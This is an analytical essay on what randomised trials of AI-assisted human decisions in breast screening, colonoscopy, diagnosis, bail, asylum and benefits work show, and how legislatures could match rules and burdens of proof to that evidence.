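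In MASAI, the AI mainly determined how many radiologists would read each scan, a very different role from ranking every applicant for a manager. Each woman's scan had an average of 1.15 readings instead of 2.07, so for most women the software replaced the second radiologist. A radiologist still read every scan, which would satisfy a law requiring a person to make the final decision, even though software alone determined which women would have only one reader.

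Because the trial tested the scores and the marks together, we can't tell which accounts for the extra cancers found. A Korean study came closer to testing advice on every case. Radiologists there read mammograms alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that they found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. The women were not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence than MASAI.

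A single reader may also be less careful when the software flags nothing. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten British breast-screening readers each examined 60 cases, with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. A Swedish radiologist reading a low-scoring scan is in a similar position, with no colleague to catch the mistake. MASAI's interval-cancer results suggest that such lapses did not outweigh the benefits, at least with the software it used.

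If Sweden banned this use of AI, radiologists would have to do about 48,000 more readings for every 53,000 women, in a specialty that is already short of staff.

### Colonoscopy in US veterans' hospitals

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the video and draws boxes around possible growths. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

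Across 44 randomised trials of colonoscopy, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Results in ordinary practice have been less impressive. Stanford, where Zhou works, tried the software for three months, saw no significant difference in detection and stopped using it.

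The largest test in ordinary practice took place in US veterans' hospitals. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) used records of 334,200 colonoscopies to compare 42 randomly chosen facilities that received computer-aided detection software with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those without it. The difference between those changes is 4.9 percentage points, which means adenomas were found in about one more patient in every 20.

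The researchers did not know in which examinations doctors had switched the software on, so the study measured the effect of hospitals making AI available and leaving doctors free to ignore it, as a permissive law would. About three-quarters of the 124 doctors who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up examinations, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Detection improved both among doctors who had been good at finding adenomas and among those who had been poor at it.

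Patients of endoscopists with high detection rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer later. Henry and East (2026) suggest in a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, that this is probably because those doctors inspect the bowel more thoroughly. If AI mostly points out tiny adenomas already in view, it could raise detection rates without making the inspection more thorough. The veterans' study can't rule this out, because it had no data on the size of the growths. The study found no significant difference in the number of cancers detected.

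The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, and that doctors using AI remove 11% to 39% more harmless growths. In an analysis of US health records, covered by GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026), the rate of cancers appearing between examinations was almost half what it had been under earlier practice. Patients care about this outcome, but other things may also have changed between the two periods.

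The veterans' health service has since bought the software for all its facilities. Relying on the stand-in measure was a reasonable risk, but the purchase leaves no facilities without AI to compare against when checking whether the decision was right.

### Did Polish endoscopists lose their skills?

Four Polish centres introduced similar software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who got used to the software became less motivated and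 less focused without it.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from other changes that happened at the same time. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou considers that omission important because doctors find less when they hurry.

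The study also found that, after the software arrived, doctors using it detected adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had detected without it a few months earlier. Deskilling does not easily explain this drop. If the software helps, as it did in the veterans' hospitals, the loss of skill would have to be severe to cancel out that help completely. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. After statistical adjustment, this difference could also be due to chance.

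Budzyń and colleagues used the same figure to argue that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. In most trials, the same doctors perform examinations with and without AI, and using it may make them worse at the unaided ones. In Poland, the software seemed to add 2.9 percentage points compared with unaided examinations from the same months, even though detection with it was lower than before its introduction. The veterans' study largely avoids this problem because its comparison hospitals had not received the software.

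To test what happens when AI is taken away, Norwegian researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
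|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. But the study was small, and the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23% within the margin of error. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of nearly a year and a half passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill.

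Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025, *Endoscopy*), a Japanese study, fits this explanation poorly. It followed doctors at one hospital for three years. Half the rooms had AI and the doctors worked in both kinds, much as the Polish doctors used AI on some days and not others. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas kept improving.

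Okumura's study was not randomised either. Henry and East noticed that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without AI and only 16 in an equally large group examined with it. They worry that the boxes draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, whereas the software mainly helps doctors find smaller, subtler growths. Okumura's group thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that nobody measured. That is plausible, but if so, such differences could also have affected the finding that skills held up.

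### Diagnosis with language models

AI has helped more in screening than in diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests this may be because AI's output is easier to check in screening. A doctor can look at the spot AI has boxed on a video, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

The best-known trial of AI-assisted diagnosis is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors six difficult written cases and let half the doctors consult GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

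Later models are stronger. The medical reference service Epocrates reports that OpenAI's o1 outperformed doctors on several diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases, in a 2026 study published in *Science*. The study did not test doctors using o1. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a trial with 46 doctors who assess skin conditions. They became more accurate with a model's help, though some also relied on it when it was wrong.

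A trial in Kenya measured what happened to patients, whereas all of the studies above measured answers to cases. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red alert. The tool can assess only what the clinician has already typed, and the clinician can ignore the alert. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without it. They saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

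Epocrates reports that reviewers who did not know which clinicians had used the AI tool judged that clinicians with the tool made more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans. But according to the medical education site ReachMD, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

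Better decisions may have had little effect because most patients in primary care recover anyway. Only about 200 of the 9,691 had a treatment failure. With so few, the margin of error is at least half a percentage point, so the tool could have prevented one failure in ten without the trial detecting it. Two weeks is also a short time to follow patients. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to refer a child, who may need surgery, instead of sending the child home. A missed diagnosis like that might not show up as a treatment failure until long after the fourteenth day.

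The Kenyan result gives a legislature only a weak argument for or against banning the tool. It gives no sign that a ban would protect patients, and it doesn't show that they would lose much from one. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, which may give better advice.

A law that barred doctors from using AI would also leave their patients free to ask a chatbot about symptoms at home. Patients might leave out an important detail or fail to pick the right suggestion from several, and they are less well placed than their doctors to judge the chatbot's answers.

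### What deskilling would justify

If the Polish result is right and endoscopists find fewer adenomas on their own after using AI, whether that is a reason to restrict AI depends on how often they have to work without it. Suppose a hospital's detection rate rose 4.9 points when the software was on, as in the veterans' hospitals, and fell 6 points when it was off, as in Poland. The hospital would find adenomas in more patients than if it had never bought the software, as long as the software was on in more than about 55% of examinations. At 95%, the gain would be about four patients per hundred. A ban would preserve the doctors' unaided skill, but they would have to do every examination without AI.

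The software will sometimes be unavailable, because it fails or because a doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it. The Polish study is more relevant to a sudden failure, because its doctors had been using AI in the same weeks, and its results are more worrying. The Norwegian study is more relevant if a hospital withdraws the software for good, and its results are fairly reassuring.

Doctors' skill also matters when the software is running but makes mistakes. As long as the software's quality stays the same, the detection rate with AI already includes any harm from doctors' reduced attention, so it would be a mistake to count that harm again as deskilling. But the software could get worse, perhaps after an update or a change in the hospital's cameras. Doctors who had lost the habit of looking for themselves would then miss growths they would once have caught.

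Regulators could require doctors to keep practising without AI, which would be milder than a ban. The Decoder reported that experts called for this after the Polish study. But the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they did almost half their examinations without AI in the later period. The Japanese doctors had a similar mix of examinations with and without AI, and their detection rate held up. So it is far from clear that regular unaided work prevents deskilling, or how much would be enough.

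Unaided practice also puts patients at risk. If the veterans' result holds elsewhere, about one patient in 20 examined without AI would leave with an adenoma that the doctor would have found with it. Hospitals could avoid this risk by testing doctors on recorded videos in which the growths are already known. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes regular audits of clinicians' unaided competence, but notes that researchers would first need to show that such audits work.

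Trainees may need a different rule from experienced doctors. Dominitz asked in GI & Hepatology News whether trainees will learn to look for the AI's green boxes instead of growths. A medical board could require them to reach a set standard without AI before they use it. But in Norway, only the less experienced endoscopists clearly found more growths with AI, so their patients would lose that benefit while they trained without it.

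## What must a study measure to support a rule?

The medical trials mostly tested doctors and software together, but many laws that keep a person in charge require tests of the software alone. Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia University, pointed out this mismatch in *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022), an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute. Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact cases, but it requires bias tests of the system's output. Washington State's facial recognition law requires meaningful human review, but it sets out detailed tests of the software's error rates. Gillis argued that if a person decides, regulators should assess the decisions the person and the software produce together.

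Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions about risk scores: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

### Fair software and unfair decisions

Testing the software alone can also give the wrong answer about discrimination. Suppose a manager believes that male applicants average 60 on a skills test and female applicants 50, when both groups really average 58. Software that ignores gender reports that applicants like these average 58. She had expected 55, so she raises both her estimates by 3, to 63 and 53, and the gap stays at 10. If the software instead reports separate averages for men and women, both 58, and she believes it, the gap disappears. An auditor who looked only at the software would probably prefer the version that ignores gender.

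*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) proves that leaving a characteristic such as gender out of a machine's prediction can increase disparities in the human decisions it informs, and tests this in an experiment. Participants estimated people's scores on a maths test from their age, gender and education, with the average score of similar people as a guide. When the average combined men and women, participants predicted that men would do better overall, although women had done better. When men and women had separate averages, the predicted gap was indistinguishable from zero.

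These results were preliminary and came from one laboratory task. Participants also did not seem to rate women lower than men of the same age and education. They misunderstood how education relates to scores for each gender, and the separate averages corrected that. A legislature may have other good reasons to stop employers using gender, but if it aims to reduce the gender gap in hiring, it needs to test what managers do with the software's output.

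### What a study has to fix

A study needs to specify the decision, the people who make it, the AI help they get, the comparison, the outcome for those affected, how it counts errors by group, and the time span. Changing any one of these can reverse the result.

To measure the exact decision, a study must weigh each kind of mistake by how bad it is. Suppose an official must decide whether to inspect buildings that each have a 30% chance of a dangerous fault. If missing a fault is ten times as bad as making a wasted visit, she should inspect them all, even though she will find nothing in about 70% of them. In a study that counted both mistakes equally, she would score about 30%. If an AI persuaded her to inspect none of them, her score would rise to about 70%, even though she would miss every fault.

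Many experiments do not give participants enough information to work out the best decision, including how the researchers will score it. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which concluded that people had decided badly in some way. Only 10 of those 39 gave any group of participants this information. In the other 29, some participants may have been pursuing a different goal from the one the researchers intended. Some of the apparent misuse of AI advice may therefore be due to unclear instructions.

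Who takes part in a study matters because novices and experts can respond to the same tool in opposite ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and 20 of those studies used novices. In the Norwegian colonoscopy study, only the less experienced doctors clearly found more growths with AI, so a hospital of experienced doctors could easily have bought the software because of results that did not apply to them. Raees and Papangelis also warn against relying on questionnaires about trust. A person can trust a system highly and still accept its advice when it is wrong.

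Researchers sometimes test better help than people will get in practice. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a pilot in which a language model summarised interview transcripts for UK asylum officials. Technical specialists first checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot tested only the summaries they had approved. If the department used the tool without that check, officials would also see the bad summaries, which could cause harm that the pilot did not measure.

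A study should compare AI use with what would happen under the rule. MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, compared readings by AI and usually one radiologist with readings by two radiologists, so it is weak evidence for a country where one radiologist reads each scan. The comparison can also fail if people assigned to work without AI use it anyway. If managers in that group secretly use ChatGPT on their phones, a trial may find no difference between the groups even though an effective ban would do harm.

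Kenyan clinicians made better decisions with AI, but their patients did not do measurably better, so whether the tool looked useful depended on which outcome was used to judge it. An average can also hide a rise in mistakes affecting one group. Suppose an AI cuts wrongful rejections from 100 to 80 in every thousand job applicants, but wrongful rejections of people with foreign qualifications rise from 10 to 25. The employer would see an improvement, but a regulator concerned with discrimination would see a reason to intervene.

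### What changes with repeated use

Most people who use AI at work will use it hundreds of times, and their later decisions with it may be quite different from their first. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that a study could measure at any given time.

Y(past, now) is the percentage of decisions people get right. The first number is 1 if they had the AI for all their earlier decisions and 0 if they never had it. The second is 1 if they have it now and 0 if they don't. If, after a year, people who have never used the AI get 80% right, then Y(0,0) = 80.

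| Effect | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate (δ) | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 86 − 80 = +6 |
| Habituation (Δ) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 82 − 86 = −4 |
| Global (τ = δ + Δ) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 82 − 80 = +2 |
| Skilling (λ) | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 75 − 80 = −5 |

A one-afternoon experiment would measure a gain of about 6 points. A legislature deciding whether to allow the tool for years should care about the 2 points that remain once people are used to it. The skilling effect measures how regular users do when they suddenly have to work without the tool. They do 5 points worse than if they had never had it, which would be evidence of deskilling.

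These numbers also show that a ban sacrifices more accuracy once people depend on the tool. An office that has never used it forgoes a 2-point gain, but in an office where everyone has used it for a year, accuracy falls from 82% to 75% on the day the ban begins. The skilling effect on that day does not show how quickly people would recover, so researchers would have to keep measuring accuracy afterward.

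The remedy may depend on how a tool's effect changes over time. If the tool does harm at first but helps later, people may need to practise before using it on real cases. If it helps at first and the benefit fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest retraining people, or showing the advice only where it is most likely to help. But a fading benefit could mean that people have started to accept everything the AI recommends, or to ignore it. Researchers cannot tell which from the four numbers alone, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the users as well.

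A study also needs to give the AI to some new users near its end. Suppose the AI's benefit falls from 6 points in the first month to 2 in the twelfth. If people who first get the AI in month twelve gain 6 points, the regular users' habits explain the fall. If the new users also gain only 2, something else has changed, perhaps the mix of cases or how well people decide without the AI.

### Why randomising case by case misleads

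In Dane County, the judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. This kind of design assumes that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect how the judge handles the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this because people like to decide consistently. A judge who sees a score only half the time may settle into a routine that doesn't depend on it.

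Suppose a judge and a formula disagree in 20 of every 100 cases. In a trial that shows her the formula's score in half her cases, she follows it in 40% of the disagreements where she sees it. If she always saw the score, she would follow it in 60%. The trial would suggest that the score changes 8 of every 100 decisions where she sees it, but after a full rollout it would change 12.

The trial could also exaggerate the effect. If she can act on only a limited number of warnings, she may heed them when they are occasional but ignore them when every case has a score.

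Raji and Liu simulated several such judges using the Dane County data. Under their assumptions, changing how often each judge saw the scores altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulations do not show that the real judge behaved in any of these ways. Imai and colleagues had tested for influence between cases and found none. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not detect this kind of influence, because it rearranged which cases had scores without changing the overall share of cases that had them.

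### A staggered trial

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead, with different dates for starting or stopping use of the AI. In their illustration, 20 people make decisions over five periods. Some have the AI throughout and some never have it. Others get it in period two, three, four or five, and the rest lose it in one of those periods.

In period three, for example, the researchers can compare people who have never had the AI, people who have just received it, people who have always had it and people who have just lost it. These comparisons provide all four effects at once. Wang and Baiocchi call this design a stepped double wedge because the start and stop dates form two staircases on a chart.

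The staggered trial needs many people because each start or stop date needs its own group. In a simulation where users gradually deferred more to the AI, if their habits changed a lot, the trial needed more than about 175 people to estimate the overall effect better than case-by-case randomisation, and about 3,700 if their habits changed little. A researcher who wants only the overall effect would do better to give half the people the AI throughout and the other half none.

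The method also assumes that the AI stays the same and recommends one decision, so it doesn't fit a chatbot that people can question and that remembers their preferences. Another assumption is that colleagues don't influence each other. If they do, researchers may have to randomise whole offices.

Few trials have examined whether an algorithm's effect on decisions changes with use or persists after people lose access to it. Wang and Baiocchi found 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions in papers from January 2023 to June 2026. All of them had people use the algorithm more than once, but only 51 examined either question. An AI research tool read the papers first, and Wang corrected its answer on this point for 36 trials, so the count of 51 depends partly on one person's judgement. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases.

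### How many decisions a study needs

Suppose benefits officers get 80% of claims right on their own, and a legislature wants to know whether an AI would raise that to 84%. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If every decision were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.16) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,440

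One officer's decisions are not independent, because a careful officer will get more of them right than a careless one. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one officer's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different officers) to 1 (all the same). If it is 0.05 and each officer decides 50 claims, the study needs 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45 times as many decisions as it would if decisions were independent. Each group then needs about 5,000 decisions, or 100 officers.

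Giving each officer more claims does little to reduce the number of officers needed. Even if each officer decided thousands of claims, the study would still need at least 72 officers in each group, because extra claims only add information about the same people. The study could use fewer officers if each worked both with and without the AI, but habits from one condition could then carry over to the other.

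The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 people, and the median number of decisions per person was 28. With the same assumptions and two equal groups, a trial of that size could reliably detect a rise from 80% to about 86%, but would often miss a rise to 84%. In an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year, that 4-point rise amounts to 4,000 claims. So when a small trial reports no significant difference, a legislature should check the margin of error before concluding that the tool is useless or harmless.

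Stricter significance thresholds and comparisons between groups require larger studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. That would raise the required number of officers in each group from 100 to about 170. Testing whether the AI helps one group of claimants 4 points more than another group of equal size takes roughly four times as many independent decisions as testing for a 4-point gain overall.

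### Decisions with no agreed right answer

A benefits claimant either meets the conditions or does not, at least in principle, but no later event can show that a burglar should have received four years in prison instead of five. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed risk scores partly because reoffending is fairly easy to count, unlike the right amount of damages or the legal correctness of an opinion. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can show that people decided badly only if each case has a known outcome to judge the decision against. A study of sentencing can therefore show that AI changed the sentences, but it needs other evidence to show that they improved.

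Consistency is one thing a study can measure. Researchers could give ten judges the same file, with and without an AI's suggestion. If their sentences ranged from two to eight years without it and from four to six with it, an offender's punishment would depend less on which judge he got. But if the AI's suggestion were too harsh, the judges would be agreeing on an unfair sentence. Consistency is more persuasive when the judges also respond to differences between cases that ought to matter, such as whether a burglar was armed.

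Reversals on appeal provide an independent opinion, but only about cases that somebody appeals. An asylum office that granted every claim would have no refusals to appeal, and one whose applicants could not find lawyers might also have few reversals. Appeals can also take years, and judges may defer to the original decision even if they would have decided differently. Reversal rates are therefore most useful when researchers randomly assign AI help and report how many people were refused and how many appealed.

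Expert reviewers can also assess the quality of the reasons given for a decision without knowing who had AI help. Their main difficulty is that a language model can make weak reasons sound good. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that fluency and length can raise scores without real improvement. Reviewers should therefore check the reasons against the file. In an asylum case, they may disagree about whether the applicant is credible, but they can much more easily establish whether the decision described her account correctly and answered her main argument.

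The Home Office's asylum pilot illustrates how hard it is to show that a tool does no harm. Officials who had AI summaries took 23 minutes less to review a transcript, a reduction of about a third. The department checked a sample of decisions through its internal quality review, found that similar proportions passed with and without the tool, and concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality".

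That conclusion is too strong. Officials logged 334 cases with the summaries and 95 without them, and the reviewers checked only some of them. If about 80% of decisions normally passed, even a review of all 429 cases could not have reliably detected a change smaller than about 13 percentage points. The department chose the offices because they were available and did not assign the tool at random. It acknowledged that it had too few cases to test fully for differences between groups of applicants.

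It investigated over-reliance by interviewing officials, none of whom felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. But an official who had missed a fact because the summary left it out could honestly have said the same. A parliamentary question in April 2026 was about how the department monitors the summaries for missing or inaccurate information. The minister, Alex Norris, replied in part that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim and that it is an aid to their work, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). An aid can still change the outcome, so a full evaluation would include the faulty summaries and compare officials' decisions after reading them with their decisions from the transcripts.

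### Will the result survive the next model?

An AI model can be replaced before a trial of it is finished. In early 2025, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. A second study began in August with newer tools. Among ten programmers who took part in both, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI, though the true figure could range from 38% less to 9% more. Programming is different from making decisions about people, but a law based on the first result might have been out of date within a year.

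METR considers the second estimate unreliable because the study lost the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. The loss of people and tasks that AI helps most will affect studies of other professions too. A trial of AI in hiring, for example, could end up with only managers who had never found it useful, because the others would not agree to work without it.

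One response is for researchers to make narrower claims. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells them to keep the same model version throughout a trial and to treat a single study as evidence about one particular setup. Following its template for reporting results, a hiring study might report that, among experienced recruiters choosing warehouse staff, access to version 3 of a ranking tool raised the share of good choices by 4 percentage points over six months, compared with reading CVs alone. A legislator who read that sentence would be less likely to apply the result to bail decisions.

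Keeping the version fixed makes a result easier to interpret, but it doesn't keep the result valid for longer. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people experienced in running such trials and describes some emerging solutions, including standard sets of tasks and testing systems that track versions. With these, researchers could run a new model on the same thousand claims as the old one and quickly measure how accurate it is on its own. They would still need human participants to find out how officers respond to it.

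Accuracy figures will probably go out of date sooner than findings about workflow. For example, a referee with five minutes per ruling in Nevada benefit cases could hardly read the transcript, whichever model drafts the rulings.

Findings about human behaviour fall in between. In Vaccaro and colleagues' two reviews, the overall pattern still held with generative AI, but the finding about explanations did not.

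People may check less carefully when mistakes are rare, so researchers can prepare for better models by varying the AI's error rate. They could measure how often officers accept right and wrong advice when the AI is wrong in 20%, 5% and 1% of cases. A regulator could then test a new model's accuracy and use the closest result to predict how officers would perform with it. The prediction would fail if the new model made more convincing mistakes, so the regulator would still want a smaller trial with real users.

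### Matching the evidence to the rule

The table covers the kinds of rule a legislature might choose in order to improve decisions. Rules that rest on moral grounds, such as a right to a human judge, do not depend on what the studies find. Every comparison should last long enough for people to get used to the AI, and should separately count serious mistakes and mistakes that affect particular groups.

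| Rule | Finding that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at any stage | People decide worse with AI, whichever part of the work it does. | People decide better with AI in at least one part of the work. |
| No AI at one stage | Final decisions improve when people do that stage unaided and use AI for the rest. | Final decisions get worse when people do that stage unaided. |
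| AI only after the person has recorded a view | People who decide first reach better final decisions than people who see the AI's answer first. | People who decide first cling to their mistakes and end up less accurate. |
| AI allowed if a person decides | People decide better with AI than without it, and are right more often than wrong when they override it. | People decide worse with AI than without it, or their overrides are mostly wrong. |
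| AI allowed once tested | Products differ widely, and the test predicts which ones improve people's decisions. | Products that pass the test help people no more than products that fail it. |
| AI required | People who must look at the AI's advice decide better than people who may ignore it. | People who must look at it do no better than people who may ignore it. |

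## Who should carry the burden of proof, and what form should the rule take?

Researchers have run useful trials on bail, child protection and a few medical tasks. For most other decisions, such as whom to dismiss or how long a prison sentence should be, legislators have little evidence about whether AI help does good or harm. They still have to decide what people may do in the meantime. While evidence is lacking, people may not use a tool if the law requires its supporters to prove that it helps, but they may use it if the law requires its opponents to prove that it does harm.

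### Three defaults

The strictest default forbids AI help until someone shows it is safe. Senator Warren and her colleagues wanted this for Medicare coverage denials. Green defends a version of it for government agencies.

The loosest default allows AI help until someone shows that it does harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises this position and quotes several people who lean towards it. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that regulators should not depart from existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, dismissed action on AI discrimination because there had not been "massive evidence" of it. Castro's principle that whatever is legal for a person should generally be legal for an AI has much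 the same effect as this default.

A law can also allow AI help on condition that someone tests it. How restrictive this is depends a lot on whether anyone may use the tool during the test. If a hospital has to wait two years for the results of a trial elsewhere, the condition is a two-year ban for that hospital. The condition is much closer to permission if the hospital may start using the tool at once with half its doctors and compare them with the other half.

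### What Green would make an agency prove

Under Green's procedure, an agency that wants to use an algorithm in important decisions would first have to write a report justifying that use. Green would prohibit some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the algorithm became.

For other uses, the agency must consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should do most of the deciding, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. In all other cases, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

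The agency must also show that its staff can do the checking it plans to rely on. Green suggests quick experiments with laypeople, then experiments with the staff who would use the tool, then monitoring once it is in use. He would presume that human oversight does not work unless the agency proves otherwise.

The agency then publishes its report and may not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body has approved it. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans, invite comments and explain how they responded.

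This procedure would have changed what happened in Dane County, which adopted its bail score before it knew the results of its own trial. But it might also have kept out Colorado's child-protection score. That score seems to have helped because experienced teams used it when discussing complicated cases, and an experiment with laypeople could easily have missed the benefit. The evidence of that benefit came from a trial with real families, so a rule like Green's needs an exception for controlled trials.

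Green's procedure is also one-sided, because it requires an agency to justify using an algorithm but not to justify leaving decisions to staff who may be doing badly without one. Green replies that an agency can reform its work in other ways. That is true, but the procedure does not require it to.

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) gives US states similar advice. It argues that too many leaders discuss how to use AI before asking whether it belongs in the decision. By 2024, 59% of state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available, so a state that asked this question only about new purchases would never examine the tools it already has.

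### Testing oversight and limiting use

While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, the economist Johannes Walter argued in *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023) that it should require a test of every high-risk use, to establish whether people can judge the AI's advice and overrule it when necessary. In *The Parliament Magazine*, he asked for these tests to be randomised trials. The final Act requires makers to design for human oversight, but not to run a trial showing that it works.

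In its simplest form, Walter's test would compare the results under human oversight with what the AI would have achieved alone, but not with what the human would have achieved alone. The benefits officer would fail this test because she got 876 claims right with the AI's help and the AI alone got 900 right, even though she got only 800 right unaided.

It is also unclear what should happen after a failed test. In his policy brief, Walter proposed limiting or prohibiting human oversight where it does not prevent harm. In this example, that would mean letting the AI decide all 1,000 claims, which many laws forbid. In the magazine, he wrote that a system should not go into use in its current form if it has biases that oversight cannot prevent. If a regulator responded to the officer's failure in the same way by taking the AI away, she would go back to 800. A law that requires tests therefore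 has to specify what happens after each result.

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose a "validity case". An institution that relies on an AI's output about a person would have to state exactly how it interprets the output and give evidence for that interpretation. An assessor would then allow only the uses that the evidence supports.

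In their main example, an employer has a model that predicts whether a new employee will stay for a year. The model did well on past employees. Managers read a low score as a sign that an applicant is not diligent, and the employer wants to reject low scorers automatically. The assessor would make the employer drop the claim about diligence, because people leave jobs for many other reasons, including bad working conditions. The employer could not start automatic rejection until it had evidence that the model works for all applicants, not only the kind of people it used to hire, and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment.

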